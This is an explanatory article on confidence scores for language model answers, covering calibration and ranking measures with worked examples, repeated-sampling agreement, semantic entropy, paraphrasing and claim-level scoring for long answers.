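# Confidence Estimation for Language Model Answers: Sub-Questions and Repeated Sampling

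## What a confidence score is and how its quality is measured

A confidence score is a number attached to a language model's answer, meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. Users need one because the wording of an answer is little help in judging whether it is correct, since a model can produce a wrong date as fluently as a right one. Researchers can compute the score in several ways and judge its quality with a standard set of measures, most of them much older than language models.

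Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a typical case in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in what year work began on the second longest road tunnel in the world, and the model answered 2002. The reference answer is 1992. Their prompt told the model to give only its best single answer, even when unsure, so it returned a year with no sign of doubt. When the researchers asked it two smaller questions, it correctly named the Yamate Tunnel as the second longest and 1992 as the year work on it began.

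This is a multi-hop question, one that requires linking two or more facts in sequence. Each link is a hop. *PRISMA* (2026), which describes a system for answering such questions from documents, stresses that later hops depend on the results of earlier ones. In this example, nobody can look up the start date before knowing which tunnel to look for. The chance of failure therefore grows with the number of hops. If every hop succeeds with the same probability r once the earlier hops have succeeded, a chain of k hops succeeds with probability r^k. At r = 0.9, a four-hop chain succeeds only about 66% of the time. Models can also get each hop right separately and still miss the combined question, which this calculation does not account for. Earlier work documented this failure in GPT-3, and *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed it in newer models.

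A useful score would let the person reading "2002" decide whether to accept the answer, check it elsewhere or withhold it. Researchers call withholding an answer, or having the model reply "I don't know", abstention. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) shows that abstention can also remove many right answers. GPT-4o got 63.7% of 1,000 factual questions right when each had four options. When the researchers added a fifth option, to decline, and a prompt that urged caution, the model declined 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. Wrong answers fell by 23 percentage points and right answers by 34. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. Abstention is useful when the score behind it flags the wrong answers and few of the right ones.

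### Where the score comes from

Token probabilities are the most direct source of a confidence score. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each candidate. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives a probability for the whole answer. Longer answers get lower probabilities simply because of their length, and different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", split its probability between them.

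Stated confidence is what the model reports when a user asks how sure it is, either as a percentage or as a phrase such as "almost certain".

Agreement among samples comes from asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and measuring how far the answers match.

Sub-questions break the original question into parts for the model to answer. The user can then compare the answer built from the parts with the direct answer, which the model gives to the whole question without sub-questions. The user can also combine the confidence in each part into one number instead.

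Stated confidence, agreement and sub-questions need only the model's text, so they work with models sold through a closed interface. Token probabilities need a provider that returns them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), also covers probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations and therefore require access to the model itself. Working from text alone can take a lot of compute, because agreement requires one full run per sample, while token probabilities and stated confidence require about one run in total.

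Across four models, Kumaran and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between stated confidence and confidence from token probabilities. The token probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if each value matches the fraction of answers with that score that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be correct. A score ranks well if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, regardless of the exact values. The literature often calls this discrimination. A score can easily have one property without the other.

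Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right and every answer receives a confidence score of 0.7. The scores are perfectly calibrated but useless, because they don't show which answers to check. Lin and colleagues make this point about constant scores in general. Now suppose a different score assigns 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.98 to every wrong one. A cut-off between the two values will catch every error, but a user who takes 0.98 at face value will accept all the wrong answers.

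Poor ranking is usually a worse fault than poor calibration, because poor calibration is often easy to correct. Given some questions with known answers, one can learn that answers scored 0.98 are wrong and relabel the scale. Relabelling can't fix the constant score of 0.7, because it gives right and wrong answers the same score. Kumaran and colleagues made a similar correction with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The best constant for GPT-4o, fitted on 1,000 separate questions, was 4.1. A constant that far above 1 means the original probabilities were much too extreme. They describe the ranking as unaffected, but this is only approximately true, because with four options per question temperature scaling can reorder some answers to different questions.

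### The measures, worked on four answers

Take four answers with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The answers scored 0.9 and 0.6 are correct; the other two are wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the fraction correct:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |fraction correct − average score|

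The best possible ECE is zero. With ten bins of equal width, each of the four answers falls in its own bin, the gaps are 0.1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and the ECE is their average, 0.40. With two bins split at 0.5, the upper bin holds three answers with an average score of 0.77 and 67% correct, and the lower bin holds the wrong answer with a score of 0.3. The ECE drops to 0.15, even though the scores are the same. Using only four answers exaggerates the problem, but Lin and colleagues report that the choice of bins can also change how methods rank in real comparisons, so small differences in ECE deserve little weight.

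The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence score and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the calculation needs no bins. In the example, the squared distances are 0.01, 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09, which average 0.225. Most of the total comes from the one confident mistake. A constant score of 0.5 would get 0.25 on these answers, so the example score is only slightly better than an uninformative one. The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation, which makes it a fair overall measure, but a bad value does not show which of the two is poor.

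AUROC measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Of the four answers, the correct ones score 0.9 and 0.6 and the wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.3, which makes four pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.8, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

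The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the acceptance threshold falls. According to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a random score gives the diagonal, and a perfect one reaches the top left corner. For the four answers, the area is again 0.75.

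Replacing the four scores with 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, in the same order, leaves the AUROC at 0.75 but more than doubles the Brier score, to 0.47. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC to compare stated confidence with agreement because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Models often report confidence on a skewed scale, and agreement changes in coarse steps that depend on the number of samples. There is little reason to treat either number as a probability, but both can still put answers in a useful order.

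Real scores diverge in the same way. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) tested several scores on Llama 3.2, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. One score, labeled "combined" in the paper's table, multiplies a token-probability term by a measure of disagreement among samples.

| Question set | Lowest ECE | Highest AUROC |
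|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | Stated confidence over several samples, 0.146 | Combined, 0.687 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (answer is in a passage) | Combined, 0.062 | Combined, 0.844 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Agreement, 0.134 | Token probability and combined, 0.841 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Combined, 0.081 | Token probability, 0.838 |

SQuAD is the only dataset on which one score has both the best ECE and the best AUROC. Some of the ECE differences are small, given that the sets have 500 questions or fewer. The ECE figures for token probability and the combined score are also harder to interpret, because the researchers clipped these scores and rescaled them to between 0 and 1 over the evaluation set, and there is no particular reason this should produce probabilities. The AUROC figures hardly depend on this procedure.

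A score can be both poorly calibrated and poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On GSM8K, the same model's stated confidence from a single answer averaged 98.8%, while its accuracy was 65.1%. The ECE was 0.335, and the AUROC was 0.548, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

All these measures require each answer to be marked right or wrong under some set of rules. Madhwal and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge. It allowed numbers to be off by up to 5% but required dates to match exactly, so GPT-5.1's answer that the first Starbucks opened on March 31, 1971, instead of March 30, counted as a full error. Even a good confidence method might well have given that answer a high score.

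### Flagging wrong answers

Users usually rely on a score to decide whether to flag an answer for checking or withholding, or let it through. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. If the user flags everything below 0.7 in the four-answer example, the flagged answers are the correct one at 0.6 and the wrong one at 0.3, so precision, recall and F1 all equal 0.5. Moving the threshold can change all three measures, and where to set it depends on how much harm errors do to the user.

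Accuracy after filtering means little without the share of answers kept. Hobelsberger and colleagues withheld every answer with a combined score of 0.8 or less. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 87.1%, with 264 of 500 answers remaining. These figures imply that the rule caught 162 of the 196 wrong answers and withheld 74 correct ones. On BoolQ, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 90.9%, but the same calculation gives 90 of 105 wrong answers caught and 246 correct ones withheld. The rule's recall for wrong answers was slightly higher on BoolQ than on TriviaQA (0.86 against 0.83), but its precision was much lower (0.27 against 0.69).

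Some signals are yes/no from the start. Madhwal and colleagues flag an answer when the direct answer and the one built from sub-questions disagree, and there is no number in between. AUROC still applies, and takes a simple form. Let r be the share of wrong answers flagged and s the share of correct answers accepted (medicine calls these sensitivity and specificity). Draw one wrong and one correct answer at random. The signal orders them properly if the wrong one has a flag and the correct one does not, which happens with probability rs. The two tie if both have flags or neither does, with probability r(1 − s) + (1 − r)s, and a tie counts half. Adding up:

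AUROC = rs + ½[r(1 − s) + (1 − r)s] = (r + s) / 2

For a yes/no signal, AUROC is therefore the average of the two shares, (r + s)/2. Flagging everything gives r = 1 and s = 0, and flagging nothing gives r = 0 and s = 1, so AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

Unlike r and s, precision depends on how often the model is wrong, and so does F1, because it is calculated partly from precision. The table shows one signal, with r = 0.7 and s = 0.8, applied to 1,000 answers from three hypothetical models.

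| Wrong answers | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Precision | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 180 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 350 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 900 | 630 | 20 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The signal is equally good for both models, but the weak model's F1 is twice the strong one's because almost any flagged answer from a weak model is wrong. In the first row, 180 of the 250 flags are false alarms despite a seemingly decent AUROC of 0.75. *Mathematics of Data Science* cautions that the ROC curve can mislead when one class is rare and suggests looking at precision and recall instead.

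Results from Madhwal and colleagues show that F1 can differ widely even when AUROC is the same. Their disagreement signal has an AUROC of 0.65 both for GPT-5.1 on the Mintaka question set, where the model is wrong 14% of the time, and for the much smaller Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, where the model is wrong 88% of the time. The F1 is 0.43 for GPT-5.1 and 0.91 for Qwen3-8B.

An F1 is hard to interpret without comparing it to the F1 from flagging every answer as wrong, especially for weak models. If a fraction e of answers is wrong, flagging every answer gives a recall of 1, a precision of e and an F1 of 2e/(1 + e). For Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, this baseline is 0.94, which is higher than the signal's 0.91. For GPT-5.1 on Mintaka, the baseline is 0.24, and the signal improves on it with 0.43.

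The two signals behave differently even though they have the same AUROC. On Mintaka, the signal flags 32% of GPT-5.1's wrong answers, and the averaging formula implies that it accepts about 98% of the correct ones. On MuSiQue, it flags 91% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers but accepts only about 39% of the correct ones. A GPT-5.1 user would see few flags and miss most errors, while a Qwen3-8B user would lose most of the model's few correct answers.

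## Scoring the agreement among repeated answers

Turning the agreement among repeated answers into a confidence score takes five steps.

1. Fix the prompt. Use the same wording, instructions and examples for every sample, so that differences between answers come only from the randomness of the output. It helps to ask for a short final answer in a set format, such as "The answer is 1992", because software can then extract it.
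2. Set the temperature, a number that controls how random the output is. At 0 the model writes the most probable token every time, so repeated samples are nearly identical and their agreement means little. Higher values give less probable tokens a better chance. Most published experiments use values between 0.4 and 1.
3. Draw K answers in separate runs, so that no earlier answer is in view when the model writes the next one. Published experiments draw anywhere from five to 40, with diminishing returns.
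4. Group the answers that mean the same.
5. Compute a score from the sizes of the groups.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this kind of sampling to raise accuracy. They had models write out their reasoning, drew 40 samples per question and kept the most common final answer. With Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that the share of samples agreeing with the most common answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and suggested using it as a measure of uncertainty. On GSM8K, weighting each vote by the sample's length-adjusted token probability, instead of counting all votes equally, made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model gave all its samples similar probabilities.

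The method must also specify which answer to score. Wang and colleagues score the most common one. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) generate a separate answer at temperature 0 and score it by the fraction of ten samples that match it. The two answers are usually the same, but they can differ. Suppose six of ten samples date the start of work on the Yamate Tunnel to 1992, three say 2002 and one says 1998. If the temperature-0 answer is 2002, it scores 0.3, while the most common answer, 1992, would score 0.6.

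### Why agreement should track correctness

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the idea with two unfinished sentences. A model completing "Lionel Messi is a" puts most of its probability on "footballer", because its training data mention him often. For "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many professions. Repeated sampling reveals this difference without access to the probabilities, because the answers tend to agree when the model has learned a fact well and vary when it is guessing. For reasoning problems, Wang and colleagues argue instead that several valid lines of reasoning can lead to the one correct answer, while different mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers.

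*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) tests this intuition more widely. It states the intuition in three mathematical forms and finds support for them on eight datasets covering question answering, summarization and database query writing.

The argument depends on wrong answers being scattered. This fails if the model has learned one mistake firmly enough to repeat it, or if there are too few possible answers for the wrong ones to scatter. When a model picks yes or no at random ten times, its more common answer has an average share of 0.62. A share of 0.6 is therefore about what random guessing would produce on a yes/no question, but it is real evidence for the answer when there are thousands of possible answers. A threshold chosen on one type of question shouldn't be used for the other.

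Scoring agreement also assumes that the question has one meaning. Cole and colleagues give the example "Where does the new fallout game take place?", whose answer depends on which game in the Fallout series is new. Samples may disagree because they answer different readings of the question, even if the model would answer each reading correctly. A low score is still a useful warning, but the remedy is to clarify the question rather than look up the answer. The samples are little help in telling whether the question is ambiguous or the model doesn't know the answer. When Cole and colleagues used their scores to predict which questions human raters had marked as ambiguous, the best method was right 58% of the time, on a set where 53% of the questions were ambiguous.

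Cole and colleagues found a modest benefit from sampling with PaLM on questions with a clear meaning. On unambiguous questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the matching share had a slightly lower AUROC than token probability (0.830 against 0.843) but a better ECE (0.103 against 0.141). On TriviaQA it did better on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.844 against 0.826 and an ECE of 0.052 against 0.205. They suspect that TriviaQA contains some ambiguous questions, which would favor sampling.

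### Three formulas

Let the groups have sizes n₁ ≥ n₂ ≥ … and let pᵢ = nᵢ / K be the share of samples in group i. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to turn these shares into a score.

Agreement share = p₁

Gap = p₁ − p₂

Entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The tunnel samples split 6, 3 and 1, so the agreement share is 0.6 and the gap is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Entropy is 0 when all the samples agree. It reaches its maximum when no two agree, which is ln K for K samples, or 2.30 for ten.

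High entropy means low confidence, so users have to reverse it to get a confidence score. Lyu and colleagues divide H by the logarithm of the number of groups, m, and subtract the result from 1. (If every sample agrees, this divides zero by zero, so users have to set the score to 1 by hand.) *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides by ln K instead, so that values are comparable between experiments with different numbers of samples. The choice of divisor can change how answers rank by confidence, as three sets of ten samples show.

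| Group sizes | Share | Gap | H (nats) | 1 − H/ln m | 1 − H/ln K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.50 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

The agreement share is the same for the last two rows. The gap and the entropy score of Lyu and colleagues both put the tie at the bottom, while dividing the entropy by ln K puts it at the top because there are only two distinct answers. For a user who has to accept or reject the most common answer, the gap's ordering seems more sensible. In a tie, the choice between the two leading answers is arbitrary, whereas an answer with five votes is well ahead of five others with one vote each.

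Lyu and colleagues tested the scores on eleven models and nine reasoning datasets, with 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4. The table gives Brier scores for four of the models, where lower is better. The last column shows the best competing method they tried on each model.

| Model | Share | Entropy score | Gap | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.179 (asking the model if its answer is true) |
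| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 (token probability) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 (stated confidence) |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 (stated confidence) |

For most of these models, using any of the three formulas matters much more than which one is used. Lyu and colleagues recommend the gap or the entropy score for models trained both to follow instructions and on human feedback, which include most chat models, and the agreement share for other models. The recommendation is tentative because they could isolate the effect of human feedback in only one pair of models. The Brier score treats each value as a probability, and the gap and the entropy score are never higher than the share, so they may do better on overconfident models simply because they give lower numbers. Recalibrating the scores on questions with known answers could remove that advantage.

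In the same experiments, asking for reasoning before the answer improved the Brier scores of all the GPT models and the larger LLaMA models. The effect was mixed among the smaller models.

### Grouping by meaning: semantic entropy

All three formulas depend on how the answers are grouped. For numbers, multiple-choice letters and short names, exact matching is usually enough. Cole and colleagues only lowercased the answers and removed punctuation before matching, and more elaborate matching brought no meaningful improvement. Exact matching fails when answers are full sentences, because ten correct answers in ten different wordings would form ten groups and get the maximum entropy.

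In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed solving this problem with semantic entropy, the entropy of the distribution over the answers' meanings rather than their wordings.

1. Sample the answers as before.
2. Take the first answer and make it the first group.
3. Compare each further answer with one member of every existing group. Two answers count as equivalent if each entails the other, meaning that whenever one is true, the other must be true as well.
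4. If the answer passes this test in both directions, add it to the group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
5. Add up the token probabilities of the answers in each group. If the provider doesn't return probabilities, use the group's share of the samples.
6. Compute the entropy over the groups.

A second, smaller model does the comparison in step 3. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, which its developers had fine-tuned to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The question has to accompany each answer, because "Paris" alone is not a claim, so it can't entail "The capital of France is Paris".

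In their example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94. After the two Paris answers are grouped, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

Comparing the answers takes much less compute than sampling them. Testing every pair of ten answers in both directions takes 90 checks, but comparing each answer with one member of each existing group takes only 18 if all ten agree.

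In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed the method further. They had GPT-3.5 judge entailment and showed that the version based on counts, which needs only text, performs about as well as the one based on probabilities. They drew ten samples at temperature 1 and assessed a separate answer generated at temperature 0.1. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The method is meant to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They say it doesn't help with errors that a model makes consistently.

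Much of the benefit seems to come from grouping answers by meaning rather than from the entropy formula. With a 30-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.9 distinct meanings among ten samples when the answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Just counting the groups gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was larger on CoQA, where the model answers from a passage: counting scored 0.66 and semantic entropy 0.77.

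### When the grouping goes wrong

Farquhar and colleagues report an easily reproduced mistake. Asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the two-way test put the answers in separate groups, and the method flagged a correct answer.

Suppose ten samples contain the full date six times, the year alone ("1998") three times and "1999" once. Strict grouping gives groups of 6, 3 and 1, with a share of 0.6, a gap of 0.3 and an entropy of 0.90. If the full date and the year alone count as the same answer, the same samples form groups of 9 and 1, the share rises to 0.9, the gap rises to 0.8, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Whether strict grouping is a mistake depends on what the user asked, since "1998" should count as a different answer for someone who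 needs the exact day.

Treating different answers as equivalent hides errors. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked about the target of a cancer drug sometimes gave the correct answer, "KRAS G12C", and sometimes the incorrect "KRAS G12D". Counting these as the same answer would give full agreement. The risk is probably greatest with methods that compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, because texts that differ in one letter or digit can have very similar embeddings. For questions about dates, quantities or codes, extracting the value and comparing it exactly is safer.

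Even a good equivalence test makes mistakes fairly often. When Kuhn and colleagues checked theirs by hand on 300 generations, it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Grouping ten equivalent answers takes nine comparisons. If each has a 92.7% chance of being right and the errors are independent, at least one will be wrong about half the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but it is still worth reading a few dozen groups by hand before trusting the scores.

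Researchers have tried several replacements for the two-way test:

- *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.75, a threshold that native speakers of the languages helped to choose.
- Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, cluster the embeddings and choose the number of clusters by how compact and well separated they are. They report AUROC values competitive with the entailment version.
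- Kernel language entropy, which *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes, drops the groups altogether. It builds a graph in which the link between two answers is stronger if entailment holds in both directions than in one, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" would count as partly alike.
- Hobelsberger and colleagues average the similarity of all pairs of answers.

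Pairwise averages give lower numbers than agreement shares. When ten answers split 6, 3 and 1, 18 of the 45 pairs match, so the pairwise score is 0.40, while the share is 0.6. This may partly explain why the score used by Hobelsberger and colleagues averaged 38% on TriviaQA, although the model answered 51% of the questions correctly. The score's AUROC there was 0.793, below the 0.841 for token probability.

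Semantic entropy does better in other recent evaluations, though it is not a clear winner. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, show that the count-based version underestimates the true entropy when there are few samples, because the samples miss rare meanings. A count of the meanings, corrected for those missed, flagged wrong answers as well as or better than many more complicated methods. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that need only text, on four models and four dataset settings, and found that none was best everywhere. Hybrids that combine several signals did well under most conditions, and on questions with a fixed list of options, methods that used the list had an advantage.

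### Varying the randomness or the wording

One can also reword the question and check whether the answer stays the same. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty: disagreement among repeats, which reflects the randomness of the model's output, and disagreement among paraphrases, which reflects the model's sensitivity to the input. A model may give the same answer to ten repeats of a question but a different one when the question is reworded, which repeated sampling alone would miss.

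Paraphrases help most at low temperatures. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) reports AUROC at four temperatures for Llama 3.1 8B. Its own score uses paraphrases written by ChatGPT.

| Temperature | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.548 | 0.679 | 0.699 | 0.773 |
| Paraphrase-based score | 0.767 | 0.800 | 0.754 | 0.795 |

At a temperature of 0.3, repeated samples are so similar that semantic entropy is barely better than guessing. At 1.4, the difference between the methods is smaller than the margins of error of about 0.04 to 0.05. The paraphrase-based score also uses a different formula, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewording. Still, paraphrases seem sensible when a provider doesn't let users raise the temperature.

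The best temperature for repeated sampling is less settled. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, because higher temperatures made the samples more varied but less accurate. In the *Inv-Entropy* results, semantic entropy keeps improving up to 1.4. The studies used different models, and newer chat models may need a higher temperature to produce any variety. Farquhar and colleagues avoid most of the trade-off between variety and accuracy by generating the answer the user sees in a separate run at low temperature, so raising the temperature of the other samples can't make that answer worse.

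When the aim is better answers, varying the prompt is a weaker substitute for random sampling. Wang and colleagues tested both on GSM8K with LaMDA, an older Google model that scored 17.1% with a single answer. A majority vote over 40 orderings of the examples in the prompt reached 19.2%, and one over three different sets of examples reached 18.6%. A vote over 40 random samples reached 27.7%. However, they did not reword the question or measure the quality of a confidence score. *Just rephrase it!* (2024) argues that combining rewording with a suitable temperature might improve calibration.

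Paraphrases of the question need checking. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes an automatic procedure that picks one of seven short instructions at random, has a model rewrite the question at temperature 0.7, and strips any introductory text. It then checks that the result is not empty, differs from the original, and ends with a question mark. If the result fails, the model tries again with a stricter instruction. If that also fails, the procedure applies fixed rewriting rules.

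None of these checks tests whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. For example, "When did work begin on one of the world's longest road tunnels?" would pass all of them as a paraphrase of the question about the second longest, but different answers to it would not be evidence of uncertainty about the original question. Multi-hop questions are especially prone to this problem because losing one qualifier can change which facts the answer depends on. Running the two-way entailment test on the questions as well, or reading them, should catch most such cases.

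### Long answers

A biography or a summary contains many statements, some right and some wrong, so a single score for the whole text isn't much use. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) points out that the evidence for most methods comes from short answers, and that these methods can't score individual claims without adaptation.

SelfCheckGPT was an early solution. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write an article at temperature 0 and 20 more on the same subject at temperature 1, then checked each sentence of the first article against each of the other 20. In the best of their five versions, they prompted a language model to judge whether a sampled article supported the sentence. They counted "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and averaged these values over the 20 articles to score the sentence. A high score suggests that the sentence is made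 up.

SelfCheckGPT was tested on 238 articles that GPT-3 wrote about people and other subjects from Wikipedia. Annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Methods were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve for finding incorrect sentences, where random scores would get 73 out of 100. SelfCheckGPT got 93.4, and the best score from GPT-3's own token probabilities got 87.5. A version that replaces the language model with a small entailment model got 92.5 with much less computation. The full version needs about 20 language model calls per sentence, or around 160 for a typical eight-sentence article. Current models are far more accurate than GPT-3, and with fewer errors to find, precision would be lower.

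Sentences are a rather coarse unit, since one sentence can combine a correct birthplace with a wrong birth year. Later methods therefore have a language model split the text into claims, each stating a single fact. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compare the main ways of scoring them:

- Check each claim against every sampled text as a whole.
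- Split the samples into claims too, and compare each claim with its closest match in every sample.
- Turn each claim into a question, ask the model that question several times and measure the agreement among the answers. This is how Farquhar and colleagues apply semantic entropy to long texts.
- Build a graph that links claims to the samples that entail them, and score each claim by its position in the graph.

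*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the graph method, which samples several responses, splits them into claims, merges duplicates and links each response to the claims it entails. The number of links a claim has is its agreement count. Jiang and colleagues preferred closeness centrality, which is higher when a claim is fewer steps from everything else in the graph. If two claims each appear in only one response, closeness tends to favor the one whose response also contains widely shared claims. Using closeness improved the area under the precision-recall curve by an average of 6.8% relative to existing methods.

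In the newer comparison, Bouchard and colleagues found that checking each claim against whole samples did as well as or better than more complicated methods, including those using graphs. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. These results support the basic design of SelfCheckGPT, with claims in place of sentences. This approach also needs less computation than the graph method, because only the answer under examination has to be split into claims. Both papers report that removing low-scoring claims makes the final text more accurate.

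How to count samples that don't mention a claim matters much more for long answers than for short ones. Suppose two of ten sampled biographies support a claim, one contradicts it and seven don't mention it. Counting support gives a score of 0.2, counting the absence of contradiction gives 0.9, and leaving out the seven that don't mention it gives 0.67. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, count contradictions when they estimate the confidence of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This avoids penalizing a true but minor detail that most samples leave out, but it also gives a high score to an invented detail that no other sample contradicts. Counting support makes that invented detail score low, but the true minor detail scores low too.

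Splitting an answer into claims differs from splitting a question into sub-questions. Claims come from a finished text and can usually be checked in any order, whereas sub-questions come before the answer, and the model often has to answer one before the next can be asked. Answering the sub-questions also produces a new result to compare with the direct answer, while claim-level scoring only rates what the model has already written. In the tunnel example, the answer "2002" is a single claim, so it can't be split further, and it doesn't show which tunnel the model chose. A sub-question asking for the second longest tunnel would reveal that choice.

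## How many answers to sample, and whether to ask for stated confidence

Each extra sample requires another full run, which takes especially large amounts of compute with reasoning models because they reason at length before they answer. Del and colleagues allowed such models up to 60,000 tokens per answer and measured how much each extra sample improved the confidence score.

### Three scores on 17 tasks

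They tested three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on three tasks in mathematics, eight in science and related subjects, and six in a loose "humanities" group that includes law and business. Most of the questions are multiple choice. The prompt told the model to reason step by step, then give its answer on one line and its confidence, from 1 to 100, on another.

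The researchers drew ten samples per question. To estimate the AUROC with K samples, they picked K of the ten at random for every question, computed it, and repeated this many times. Two draws of eight from the same ten share at least six samples, so the results at K = 8 vary less between repeats than they would with fresh samples.

They compared three scores: the agreement share, the stated confidence averaged over the samples that gave the most common answer, and a combination of the two.

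Combined score = ½ × agreement share + ½ × average stated confidence

The table gives the AUROC, averaged over models and tasks.

| Subject | Score | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Agreement share | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Science | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
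| | Agreement share | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| | Agreement share | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, the combined score from two samples beats either signal alone with eight samples. It improves on a single stated confidence by 0.129 in mathematics and by 0.064 in each of the other groups. Some of that gain comes from having a second sample. The combined score improves on stated confidence averaged over the same two samples by 0.108 in mathematics and by about 0.045 in the other groups.

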